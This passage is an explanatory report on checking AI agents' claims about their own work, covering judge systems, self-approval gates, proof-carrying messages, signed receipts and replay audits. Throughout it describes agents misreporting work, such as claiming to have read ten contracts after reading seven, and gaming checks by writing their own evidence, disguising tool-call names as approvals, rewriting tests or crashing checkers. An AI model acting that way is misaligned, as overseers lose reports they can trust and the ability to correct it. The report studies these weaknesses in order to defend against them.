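Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in recorded runs, including invented claims and actions that silently changed nothing. They paired each of 637 faulty versions with a clean one. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. Gandalf flagged 74% of the faulty versions and 7% of the clean ones, even when given the full record of each run. Archipelago judges from changes in the system's state. It separated the silent failures from the clean runs perfectly but did little better than chance over all 13 types of fault. That fits its reliance on state changes, since many of the planted faults appear only in the record of the run.

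Sauron's performance depends more on access to the record of what the agent did than on claim-by-claim verification. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, its F1 fell by 0.15 without the record and by 0.03 without claim verification. Dropping verification also cut the cost by 40%, but verified claims may still be worth paying for because they let a person see why Sauron reached a verdict.

Real errors were harder to find than planted ones. On TRAIL, a collection of agent runs in which people had marked the errors, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol located 73% of the errors in research tasks and 43% in coding tasks. It named the right type of error for 44% and 10%, respectively. Both rival systems did worse. Sauron was at a disadvantage because it is designed to compare the recorded run with the final state, and here it had only the recorded runs.

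The researchers built Sauron to grade agents and possibly to supply rewards in training, but they have not tested it against agents that learn to exploit it. They warn that text an agent writes into its files could still influence the model-based checks.

### Pramāṇa's four types of claim

Sauron extracts the claims itself after the work is finished. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) instead proposes that agents attach checkable claims to their output as they produce it, in a standard format that any other system can read. Each claim has one of four types, which determines how it is checked.

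| Type | How to check it | Example from the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Fetch the original record and compare the value | "I opened ten files" |
| Citation | Fetch the source and check the quoted text | "Clause 9 allows 30 days' notice", with the clause quoted |
| Inference | Repeat the reasoning from earlier claims | "The client can therefore leave by March" |
| Analogy | Recalculate the similarity to a known case | "Contract 6 follows the firm's standard lease" |

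Checking a measurement or citation requires no judgment, so the same claim and source always give the same result. Checking an inference or analogy sometimes does require judgment. A theorem prover can check a strictly logical inference, but a language model's answer may change from one run to the next. When a language model does the checking, the format stores its input and answer so that an auditor can repeat the check and compare the answers.

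Every check ends in "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The claim "I opened ten files" is rejected if the log shows only seven, and unverifiable if the log is missing. Sauron would return "unmet" in both cases, with a note in the second that evidence is missing. The difference matters to the law firm because a rejected claim means the agent misreported its work, while an unverifiable one may only mean the firm lost a file.

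The agent submits the claims to be checked, so a false statement in its closing message goes unchecked unless the agent submits it too. An analogy with no recorded similarity score counts as verified if the calculation produces any score, and Kadaboina advises regulated users to reject such results. The format also can't stop someone from inventing a source and citing it correctly.

Kadaboina used a program called a model checker to explore all 38,563 reachable states of the protocol's design and found no violation of rules such as "no claim is both withheld and shown to the user". This is good evidence that the design is consistent, but it doesn't measure how many false claims the format would catch in practice. An accompanying pilot on 100 programming problems tested panels of judge models, the alternative to Pramāṇa. The same panel's false-positive rate differed by about 40 percentage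 points between two collections of problems. Kadaboina suspects that flaws in the reference solutions account for much of the difference and does not present the pilot as validation of Pramāṇa. The difference is still a warning that a judge's error rate on one kind of work may not carry over to another.

### What people are needed for

Most of these measurements use human judgments as the standard, so Sauron's score of 0.96 means that it usually agrees with human graders. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron and the graders disagreed. All but three of the disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about the evidence. In 34 cases, Sauron had marked a criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, while the graders thought the agent had satisfied it overall.

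When a request is ambiguous, a person who knows what the client wanted can judge whether the work meets it. If a firm asks for "a summary of each contract" and the agent covers two nearly identical leases in one section, a lawyer can decide whether that is good enough. Software can decide this only if the lawyer has already written down whether one section may cover two leases.

A person's approval can still be wrong. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would disagree with the preferred answer 23% of the time, even on pairs they had selected for agreement. People also get tired, as users do when they click through permission prompts.

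### How much bad work gets through

How far anyone can rely on accepted work depends on the checker's two error rates and on how often the agent is wrong in the first place. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts (its miss rate), and f the share of good outputs that it rejects. Then:

share of accepted work that is wrong = pm ÷ (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

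Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and the checker rejects 5% of the good ones. It accepts the other 760 good outputs. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, 20 of the 780 accepted outputs are wrong, or 2.6%. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 120 of the 880 accepted outputs are wrong, or 13.6%.

The formula can also be used to compare the systems that Sanayei and colleagues tested on planted faults. This table lists the error rates they found. The last column applies the formula, assuming, again for illustration, that 20% of the work is wrong.

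| System | Faulty runs accepted | Clean runs rejected | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 3% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Autorubric with the full record | 16% | 13% | 4.4% |
| Gandalf with the full record | 26% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Archipelago | 42% | 50% | 17.4% |
| Gandalf | 48% | 43% | 17.4% |
| Autorubric | 49% | 68% | 27.7% |

A checker improves the accepted work only if it accepts bad work less often than good work. Autorubric in its normal form, which reads only the agent's response, accepted 49% of the faulty runs and 32% of the clean ones, so the work it accepted would contain a larger share of faulty runs than unchecked work.

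A miss rate of 60% could arise if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent misreads a termination clause. A second copy of the same model may read the clause the same way and approve the summary. If the checker always misses the errors it shares with the agent and misses 10% of the others, and s is the shared portion, then:

m = s + 0.1(1 − s)

This reaches 60% when s is about 56%. A checker that catches 90% of errors in general can therefore do very badly at checking work by a similar agent.

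Adding checkers helps only if their mistakes differ. If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong outputs will get past both. Requiring both to approve the work then cuts the share of wrong work in the example from 2.6% to 0.3%, but the share stays at 2.6% if the second checker always agrees with the first.

Judges can also favor their own writing, which is a separate problem from sharing an agent's errors. Sanayei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found this tendency in language models, but they did not systematically test whether Sauron is more lenient toward agents from its own model family.

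In the robot experiments by Bai and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra checked agents' claims that they had completed their tasks. It missed about 19% of the false claims by Codex, which also ran on GPT-6 Astra, and a larger share of those by Claude Code. In the illustrative example, a 19% miss rate would leave about 4.8% of accepted work wrong, which is much closer to the result for a 10% miss rate than to the result for 60%.

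This is encouraging, but the robot agents mostly failed to look at the scene again before declaring success, which a second look can correct. A second check would help less with the misread termination clause, because another copy of the model would misread the same words in the same way.

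## Systems that stop an agent from approving its own work

Even an accurate checker is of little use if the agent can skip or overrule it. Self-certification refusal is graded as absent, advised or enforced, according to how well a system prevents this. It counts as enforced only if the agent could not have written the approval itself.

### One harness for each grade

When a user simply gives a task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no system is in place to refuse its work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that Claude then has to decide for itself what is "good enough" and may stop too early.

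Copilot code review is an AI reviewer on the code-hosting site GitHub, where developers propose each change as a pull request. Its review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default, this assessment is advisory and does not count toward the approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Developers can read the assessment and merge the change anyway.

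GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent write pull requests but not approve them, merge them or mark them as ready for review. The agent's credentials allow it to push code to a single branch and do little else, so it can't get around these limits by writing a persuasive closing message.

Claude Code's `/goal` command is harder to grade because a separate model issues the verdict but relies on evidence that Claude helps write. The user states a completion condition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes how a small, fast model checks the condition after each turn and sends Claude back to work if it does not yet hold. The checking model reads the transcript, according to the website Mythos, and Claude writes much of that transcript. If the law firm's condition is "all ten contracts reviewed" and the agent writes that it has reviewed all ten, the agent has helped justify its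 own approval, so it also matters who writes the evidence.

### How software teams bar authors from approving changes

Software teams had rules against self-approval long before coding agents existed. A project can require another person's approval and passing tests before anyone merges a change. This is the separation of duty that Clark and Wilson borrowed from bookkeeping.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply one of them either. Otherwise a developer could have Copilot write a change and then approve it alone. The rule has no effect in projects that require no approvals, so a developer there can presumably review and merge Copilot's work alone.

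GitHub runs the automated tests in workflows, which may have access to passwords and permission to change the project. By default, workflows don't run on the agent's code until a person with write access has inspected it and clicked a button. This slows the agent down, because it can't find out whether its tests pass until then. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) announced a setting that lets workflows run without this approval.

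GitHub warns that with this setting, unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the project. An agent limited to one branch could then affect the rest of the project through the code it wrote. GitHub also tells reviewers to look closely at any change to the workflow files. This is sensible because an agent that can rewrite the tests can change what code must do to pass them.

### A gate that can read but not write

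*Verify-Gated Completion*, the May 2026 case study mentioned earlier for its ban on repairs by the verifier, describes a system in which several agents share the work. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* separates doing a task from having it accepted:

1. The system records the task's objective, its owner and the criteria for success.
2. A worker agent files a claim that the task is done, and evidence to support it.
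3. A verifier with read-only access checks the claim against eleven conditions.
4. If all eleven hold, the verifier admits the claim. Otherwise the system withholds it, and a blocked task needs a named owner and a plan for repair before it can return to the gate.

The conditions are joined by a logical "and", so one failure is enough to withhold the claim:

- The objective and success criteria are current, and no outdated information remains.
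- The worker has declared the task done, not partly done.
- Verification ran in the required mode, and the evidence meets a minimum standard.
- The task has a clear owner and someone accountable for it.
- No blocker, repair or veto is outstanding.
- Difficult tasks went through a diagnostic review before reaching an escalation board, and someone has dealt with any serious warnings.

Most of these conditions concern whether records are in order. The evidence standard comes closest to testing whether the work is right, but the worker may propose the evidence, so the law firm's agent could file "opened contracts 1 to 10" as evidence. The system's code is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the worker is really unable to write an admission record.

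The headline figure is that 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in admission. It says very little about real work, because nearly all the checks came from tests, drills and similar activity:

| Source of the check | Admitted | Blocked | Failed | No outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production work | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests, drills and other non-production activity | 1,782 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

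In production, the gate blocked almost half the claims it checked. It may have stopped a lot of bad work or been too strict, but the records don't show which, because all eight blocks were logged with the same generic reason. One burst of reporting produced 1,762 of the 1,801 checks.

The study shows that a team can build such a gate and keep a record of its decisions. It can't show that the gate reduced false reports, because the researchers never ran the same system without it. They do not claim that admitted tasks succeeded, that every decision behind an admission was correct, or that the results extend to other projects or to production in general. They also do not claim that the recovery process works, since their data contain no real rollback.

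### A checker from another model family

MCP Tool Shop's prism-verify, a small open-source program, is meant to make the checker different from the worker. The Python package index, PyPI (2026), lists 12 releases from a single account between June 2 and June 14, 2026.

A harness sends prism-verify a piece of work, such as code or a list of citations, together with what the work was meant to do and the family of the model that produced it. MCP Tool Shop's *prism-verify Handbook* describes what happens next:

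1. The program excludes the worker's model family and picks a checker from another one.
2. It removes the worker's reasoning from the submission, because a manipulated argument could raise the checker's confidence, and confirms that none is left.
3. At least three "lenses", which are separate reviews with different concerns, examine the work in parallel.
4. The program combines their findings into a verdict (accept, revise, refuse or escalate to a person) and signs a receipt.

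If no model from another family is available, the program returns the code `VERIFIER_UNAVAILABLE` and no verdict. It never uses a model from the worker's own family instead. MCP Tool Shop's *Reference* lists similar codes for other failures, including `LENS_COLLAPSE`, which means the lenses' findings overlapped too much to count as separate reviews.

The first rule works only if the caller correctly declares the worker's family. The refusal is only advisory unless the harness acts on the verdict. MCP Tool Shop's *prism-verify* also warns that anyone with full control of the machine can read the signing key stored on it. A coding agent with that much access could sign its own receipt, so the design is enforced only if the agent cannot read the key.

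MCP Tool Shop's own test of prism-verify in June 2026 used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, as the checker. The model gave the right verdict on 67% of 111 samples, though it never accepted a bad citation outright. No outside test appears to exist, so these figures are the only evidence of how well prism-verify works.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

The Proof-Carrying Message (PCM) protocol is designed to keep agents from writing their own evidence. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and claims that Alice approved the refund and the tests passed. A signature can prove which agent sent the message, but not that its claims are true.

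PCM puts a separate service, called the signer, between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent submits each tool call to the signer, which holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agent cannot write to.
2. The signer labels each result by who reported it. A result from an outside gateway that ran the call counts as attested, while a result from the agent's own process counts as the agent's word.
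3. The agent attaches log records to each claim in its message, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signatures and the records, and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

Ghosh proves a property called "no self-attestation", which means that a claim is never proven if the only records that match it are the agent's own reports of tool results. The argument has three parts. First, the agent can't forge or alter a log record without breaking the cryptography. Second, the receiver's rules return "proven" only for kinds of record that come from someone else, such as a gateway's result, an observation of network traffic or a person's approval. Third, the signer sets the field that distinguishes these records from the agent's reports, based on who contacted it. An agent can write "attested" inside its own report, but the receiver doesn't read the label from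 there.

The signer signs both kinds of record, so the signature alone can't provide this guarantee. The guarantee depends on who set the field. It also requires an honest signer and an honest gateway, and Ghosh assumes both.

Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so an agent could request permission to read a file, name that request `refund-81-approved`, and then truthfully claim that Alice approved `refund-81-approved`. An early draft of PCM accepted this as proof. The current version requires linked records of the approval, the request Alice answered and the action it concerned. The receiver can also require that the approval cover the present request, so that permission for a $5 refund doesn't authorize one for $50.

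Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of them lies. A receiver that checked only the message's signature accepted 643 of the lies, while PCM accepted ten. In five of those ten, the sender cited a passing test run from before a code change that made the tests fail. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that the agent had since overwritten. PCM marked all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own reports as unproven. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so other people may well find lies that PCM accepts.

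The current version of PCM covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website or other host, and that it wrote a file. It can't prove "I reviewed all ten contracts", because it has no claim type even for opening a file. A proven test claim means only that a command ran and reported success. PCM rejects `pytest || true`, which reports success even when the tests fail, but the agent may still have written the settings that decide which tests run.

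### Who checks the checker?

One objection to all these designs is that if an agent needs a checker, the checker needs one too, and so on without end.

Every form of verification eventually relies on something that it does not check, and in self-certification that is the party whose claim is in doubt. It is better to rely on a checker simple enough for people to inspect and test, such as the proof checker in Necula's scheme. PCM's standalone verifier has about 1,200 lines of code, and Ghosh compared it with a second verifier that shares none of that code. In an early run, the two disagreed on five messages, which exposed a flaw in the specification. After the fix, they agreed on all 926 messages.

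This reply works well for ordinary software, but PCM's small verifier still relies on the signer, and Ghosh concedes that it can confirm what the signer signed but not that the signer was right. Nobody can read through a judge model in the same way, so people can only measure how often it errs, for example by planting known faults. The regress therefore doesn't make refusal useless, but anyone who uses a judge model as a gate needs to know its error rate. They also need it to record its reasons, because people can learn little from unexplained blocks like the eight in the case study.

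### Checkers that share the worker's errors

A separate checker may make the same mistakes as the worker, and an otherwise good check can quickly become useless as these shared mistakes become more common.

Agents commonly overrate their own work, and having a separate agent evaluate it helps. Anthropic built a harness with one agent to generate work and another to evaluate it. InfoQ (2026) reports that agents had often overrated their results, especially in design. The evaluator opened live web pages, tried them out, and scored them for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic, called the separation "a strong lever" against the problem.

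It is less clear that separation helps when the worker and checker both misunderstand the task. Using a checker from another model family might help, but a weak model from another family could miss more errors than a strong one from the worker's own family. MCP Tool Shop built an option to compare the two, but its published summary gives no result for that comparison.

Its other tests show that shared errors are hard even to detect. MCP Tool Shop's *Calibration & benchmark* reports that the safeguard behind `LENS_COLLAPSE` never fired in an early test, because it compares where the lenses find faults, and those places differed. The lenses' pass-or-fail decisions were still strongly correlated, with agreement beyond chance of 0.73 to 0.81 for three pairs of lenses, where 1 is perfect. Three reviews by one model can therefore look independent but add little to each other.

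Giving the checker different evidence is a more reliable remedy. For example, a gateway's record that a test failed doesn't depend on how any model understood the code. But no such record can settle what a contract's termination clause means, so this objection still applies to work that needs interpretation.

### Gates that stop good work

Fail-closed gates also block good work. In *Verify-Gated Completion*, a second, rule-based checker would have blocked 518 of 2,044 cases, but only two of those counted as correct blocks. The researchers sensibly kept this checker advisory. PCM rejected two of 83 honest messages because a web server had answered "not found". The agents had truthfully claimed only to have reached the server, but PCM records such an answer as a failed call.

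A gate can reduce this burden if it distinguishes missing proof from evidence of a lie. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none, so a person could then review them. The case study's system also has a light mode for simple tasks, although every completion claim still goes through the gate.

If a system approved work whenever its checker broke, an agent that could crash the checker, or keep it busy until it timed out, could get approval without passing the check. Withholding approval when the checker breaks causes delays, which are worth accepting for the law firm's email but probably not for a rough internal draft.

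### One company on both sides

The last objection is about who owns the checker. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. In September, it let administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number of approvals a project requires. This option is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new changes cancel the approval.

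GitHub's documentation still requires a human to review and merge the cloud agent's pull requests. But it is unclear from the September announcement whether Copilot's approval can count as a required approval on them. If it can, the developer who requested a change might be able to merge it without involving a second person, which the rule about requesters was meant to prevent.

GitHub's coding agent still can't approve the code it writes, and a company that approves bad code will lose customers. These safeguards are reasonable for a team that mainly worries about careless or overconfident agents. They address GitHub's incentives less well, because GitHub chooses both the coding model and the reviewing model, decides how strict the reviewer is, and benefits when its agent's work passes.

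Customers can reduce the problem by choosing a reviewer from another company or, with PCM, by having someone else run the signer. Neither step helps a recipient who has no say in those choices. If the law firm runs both the agent and the gate, it could make the gate less strict before a deadline, and the client would see the same "approved" as before.

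## Signed records that an outsider can check

A receipt gives the law firm's client something to check besides the firm's word. How much it proves depends mainly on who signed it and what the signer could see.

### What a signature shows

Receipts rely on three standard tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, called a hash, that changes completely if even one character of the data changes. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a private key, which anyone with the matching public key can check. An append-only log accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable, usually because each new state of the log includes a hash of what came before. Someone with the only copy could still rebuild the whole log with altered entries, so some public logs have independent witnesses sign the latest hash.

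A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the content is true. If the law firm signed the false message "I reviewed all ten contracts", the signature would only let the client prove later who sent it.

### The company that runs the agent signs

In the simplest arrangement, the signer is the deployer, meaning the company that runs the agent. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe such a design, which they call output attestation:

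1. The agent produces an output, and the deployer's software computes its hash.
2. The software signs a record with the hash, the deployer's name, an expiry time and a random number that it uses only once.
3. The recipient looks up the deployer's public key in a trusted registry and checks the signature and the expiry time.
4. The recipient computes the hash of the output it received and compares it with the signed one. It also rejects any record whose random number it has seen before.

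Because the agent doesn't hold the key and can't fill in the record, the design still works if an attacker controls the agent, its tools' responses and the network. It fails if the attacker controls the signing software or steals the key, because they can then sign anything in the deployer's name.

Liu and Yu also cover agents that pass work to another company's agent. Suppose a bank's agent delegates a task to a contractor's agent. In a simple design, the contractor's record includes a hash of the bank's record, and only the contractor signs the link between them. Someone who stole the contractor's key could then attach a new task to any bank record they had seen, and the bank would appear to have authorized it. The stronger design requires both companies to sign the link, so the thief would need the bank's key as well. A false link can still pass the check if the thief has both keys or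 the companies collude. The second signature also makes delegation less reliable, because the task can't go ahead if the bank's signing service is offline.

On three Amazon cloud servers, creating a two-signature record took 3.651 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 5.015 milliseconds. These times exclude the model's work and connection encryption. In a local test with a real language model, 30 tasks averaged 813 milliseconds with two-signature records and 771 milliseconds without records. Tasks with the simpler records averaged 826 milliseconds, even though those records require less work, so the test was too small to measure the overhead precisely.

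### The agent and a governance service both sign

Liu and Yu's record identifies who released an output but doesn't explain why anyone allowed it. AgentBound, which Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose, is an action gate that issues receipts with its reasons:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a separate governance service checks it against three sources: the agent's permissions, rules signed by its owner, and a description from the target website of what the action does, such as whether anyone can undo it.
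2. The service applies the strictest of the three verdicts.
3. The agent signs a receipt that lists the action, the three verdicts, the outcome and the exact version of every rule.
4. The service signs the receipt and the agent's signature together.

In one example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the outcome is "review" and the receipt records that a person must approve the launch. An auditor can fetch the same versions of the rules, repeat the decision and check whether the outcome is the same.

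Kaul and colleagues assume an attacker who tricks an agent into misusing permissions it really has, for example by paying a refund that is within its limit but needs a manager's consent. They also assume that every action goes through the service and that the owner's and the service's keys stay secret. A stolen agent key isn't enough to make a valid receipt, but someone who controls the agent and has the service's key could sign a receipt for an action the service never checked. Repeating the decision would expose a verdict that contradicts the rules, but probably not a receipt that falsely records a manager's approval.

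The second signature adds little protection against a dishonest company that runs both the agent and the service. AgentBound's overhead is unknown, because Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark but leave its results to a later release.

### The service that received the action signs

An email provider knows whether an agent sent an email, and a document store knows which files it requested. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that these outside services should write the receipts, because an agent's own logs come from the party under examination. The Proof-Carrying Message protocol similarly gives more weight to an outside gateway's report than to the agent's. Figuera's protocol is called Sello:

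1. The agent contacts a service and presents an access token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and a signature on the token keeps the agent from substituting another key.
2. The service performs or refuses the action. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
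4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

This design assumes a much stronger attacker, who may control the agent, the company that runs it and all of that company's logs. Such an attacker still can't forge a receipt without a service's key.

Someone who steals a service's key can forge receipts until the service revokes it. After that, owners reject any receipt that entered the log at or after the revocation time by the log's own clock, so backdating a receipt doesn't help the thief. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can invent receipts freely. Figuera's only defense is to compare services, because a real job often involves several of them and an invented job may have a receipt from only one service.

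Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking one took 0.28. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures don't include the time to send a receipt to a public log. A service could send the receipt in the background after answering the agent.

The bigger obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026 and suggested that regulators could require receipts or that payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without them.

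### Proof that a particular agent produced the output

A company could also write a message itself and present it as its agent's work. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Its method, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), lets an outsider check that an output came from the declared agent, even if the company running the agent is malicious.

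Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the method for checking each one. For a model that the agent reaches over the internet, the main method works as follows:

1. The company running the agent opens an encrypted connection to the model's provider together with a notary, which is an outside service. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the company can read the text.
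2. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which works like a hash and fixes its content without revealing it.
3. The company shows a verifier the parts of the exchange it wants to reveal, and can hide passwords or private instructions.
4. The verifier checks those parts against the notary's signature and the agent's identity document.

The method relies on the notary and the model's provider being honest. The company could fake an exchange if it had the notary's key or the notary's help. Even with an honest notary, the company could present an old proof as new, or run the agent several times and show only the answer it liked.

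The notary's share of the work grows during a conversation because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each message. Across five models, the first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call. The 32nd message took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, and four of the five models were above three times. The abstract's figure of "typically under 3×" the time of a direct call is therefore too optimistic for long conversations.

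Grigor and colleagues also tested a faster method that sends the exchange through secure hardware. It added at most about 20% overhead, but the hardware handles the text unencrypted, so they recommend it for public data such as market prices. Their demonstration agent, which trades cryptocurrency, took 5.8 seconds per decision with a notary for its model and 4.2 with secure hardware. A few seconds hardly matter for occasional trades, but they would matter for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row.

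### One uncheckable agent in the middle

Many jobs pass through several agents. Suppose the law firm uses one agent to extract terms from the contracts, a second to compare them and a third to write the summary. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) proves that if nobody can check the second agent, checking the third can't restore confidence in the chain.

An auditor can check an agent by replay, which means running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. The agent can't invent a convenient input afterwards, because the previous agent or person in the chain signed a hash of the real one. But if the second agent in the chain can't be replayed, it may have used a different model or passed on text that an attacker wrote. Replaying the third agent, or any later one, then shows only that it correctly processed what it received.

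In Zhou's notation, the person who starts the job is at position 0. If the first uncheckable agent is at position k, nobody can trace the output of any later agent back to that person's request. A missing handover record has a similar effect, because an auditor can't replay an agent without its input.

A company can repair the chain by having a person review the second agent's output, running that step on secure hardware, or running it twice. Zhou also recommends putting the models with the most repeatable outputs in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable at the end.

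The theorem is about tracing where a result came from. A lawyer could still compare the final summary with the contracts, which would be a good check even if every agent in the chain were untraceable. The summary could also be wrong even if every agent passed replay.

### How much matching replays prove

An auditor usually can't afford to replay every job, so Zhou calculates what a sample shows. Suppose a company has secretly replaced the declared model, and the replacement's output would fail the comparison on a share p of jobs. The chance that it passes n independent replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor chooses a small probability α and rules out any p for which this chance is below α. The remaining values of p are no higher than:

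ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 300 matching replays and an α of 0.05:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Zhou uses a stricter α of 0.01, which gives a bound of about 1.5% for 300 replays. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 bad outputs in 10,000 jobs, and an attacker might need only one.

The formula applies only if every replay matched and the auditor drew the jobs independently and at random from the agent's real work. A fixed set of test questions would provide little evidence about work on real contracts. If the company can tell which jobs the auditor will replay, it can use the declared model for those and another model for the rest. The result also doesn't cover later work if the company changes the model after the audit.

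Replay also needs a model that gives similar answers each time, and many don't. Zhou ran nine models, most of them now superseded, at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, and scored pairs of outputs by the share of character positions at which they agreed. Repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987, but those of Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.169. Outputs from different models averaged 0.114, so two runs of Kimi were only slightly more alike than the outputs of two different models.

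This score is crude because one extra word near the start shifts every later character and can make two nearly identical answers look unrelated. The best single cutoff across the nine models was 0.146, which means a replay can count as a match even if 85% of the characters differ. The 1% in the worked example is therefore a limit on how often outputs fail a very loose comparison, which is much weaker than a limit on how often they are wrong.

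Zhou also planted hidden malicious behavior in three small open models, and replay caught about 99% of the altered models. They were easy to catch because the alteration had also changed their ordinary answers, and their average score against the originals was just 0.057. Zhou leaves open whether replay would catch a subtler replacement.

### A verdict that the recipient recomputes

A recipient may care less about which model ran than about whether a claim is safe to act on. Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, proposes a receipt for this purpose. A verifier checks a factual claim before an agent acts on it, and signs three inputs:

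- a state, which is "verified", "contradicted", "indeterminate" or "not evaluated"
- a confidence level between 0 and 1
- whether the claim held up when the verifier tried to undermine it

The verifier also signs a decision, "act" or "halt", and the hash of a published document with the rules for reaching it. The recipient then repeats the decision:

1. It checks the signature with the verifier's public key.
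2. It fetches the rules and confirms that their hash matches the signed one.
3. It applies the rules to the three signed inputs.
4. It halts if the result differs from the signed decision, or if the receipt is missing, invalid or out of date.

Under the current rules, the answer is "act" only if the state is "verified", the confidence reaches a set threshold and the claim survived the attempt to undermine it. Otherwise the answer is "halt", so the gate is fail-closed. Published rules can never change, so an auditor can still check an old receipt after newer rules appear.

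This is a useful safeguard against a verifier that applies its own rules wrongly, but the recipient recomputes only the last step and takes the state and confidence level from the verifier. If the verifier mistakenly signs "verified" with high confidence, the recipient's calculation will confirm "act". The same happens if someone steals the verifier's key and signs false inputs.

The receipt can also include hashes of the sources that the verifier consulted. A recipient with copies of those sources can confirm that they match, but still has to judge whether they support the claim, which is often the hard part. An earlier version of the reference verifier scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, although the rules reject low-confidence verdicts, which should filter out some of its mistakes.

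The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and the IETF's tracker listed version 03, dated October 1, 2026, as an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted. The draft expires on April 4, 2027 unless Krausz updates it. At least two outside developers have written programs from its text to check its rules on sources.

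### What each record shows about the three unread contracts

The table applies each record to the ten-contract case.

| Record | What it could show the client | How the problem could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Output attestation | The firm's system sent the false claim | The record doesn't cover which files the agent read |
| AgentBound | Which rules allowed the email | The firm may have no rule about reading all ten |
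| Sello | The document store received requests for seven files | The client sees the receipts only if the firm shares them |
| VET | The text of only seven contracts reached the model | The firm chooses which parts of the exchange to reveal |
| Replay | The declared model produces a similar claim from the same input | A false claim that the model repeats counts as a match |
| Krausz's receipt | A verifier found the claim "contradicted" | The verifier may never have checked which files the agent opened |

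VET could provide the best evidence, although its designers don't discuss this use. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request to the model, so its last request should contain the seven contracts it read and none of the other three. The notary's signature would keep the firm from adding their text later. But Grigor and colleagues suggest shortening old parts of the conversation to save time, which could remove contracts the agent did read from the last request. The client would then need to see the earlier requests too.

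Replay could easily mislead the client here. If the declared model tends to exaggerate, it may make the same false claim when the auditor reruns it, and the match would look reassuring. The auditor would have to read the recorded input to notice that three contracts were missing.

With Sello, the firm might find seven valid receipts for files and one for the email. These receipts don't prove that the agent never opened the other three contracts. The agent could have read copies somewhere else, or the log could have returned only some of the receipts. Figuera points out that a log could hold twenty matching receipts and return ten, and all ten would pass every check. Krausz's draft has the same weakness, because it requires verifiers to list every source they retrieved but has no way to detect omissions. A missing receipt is good evidence only if someone the client trusts can vouch that the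 list is complete.

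## Telling the recipient what was not checked

The law firm could keep perfect signed records of its agent's work and still send the client only the word "approved". Before relying on the summary, the client needs to know which contracts nobody reviewed. Companies disclose other things about their agents that are easy to mistake for a statement of what was not checked.

### Three kinds of disclosure

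A company can disclose that an AI acted, how it acted, or which parts of the work someone checked. In the ten-contract case, the client might receive any of these statements:

- "An AI agent wrote this summary" discloses that an AI acted.
- "The agent opened seven files, wrote a summary and sent an email" discloses how it acted.
- "The agent did not open contracts 5, 8 and 9" discloses a gap in the work.

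A client who knows that an AI wrote the summary may read it more carefully, but won't know where to look for problems. A full log of the agent's actions could have hundreds of entries, and the three unread contracts wouldn't appear in any of them, because a log records only what the agent did. The client could find out which contracts weren't read only by comparing the log with a list of all ten.

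### What developers disclose about their agents

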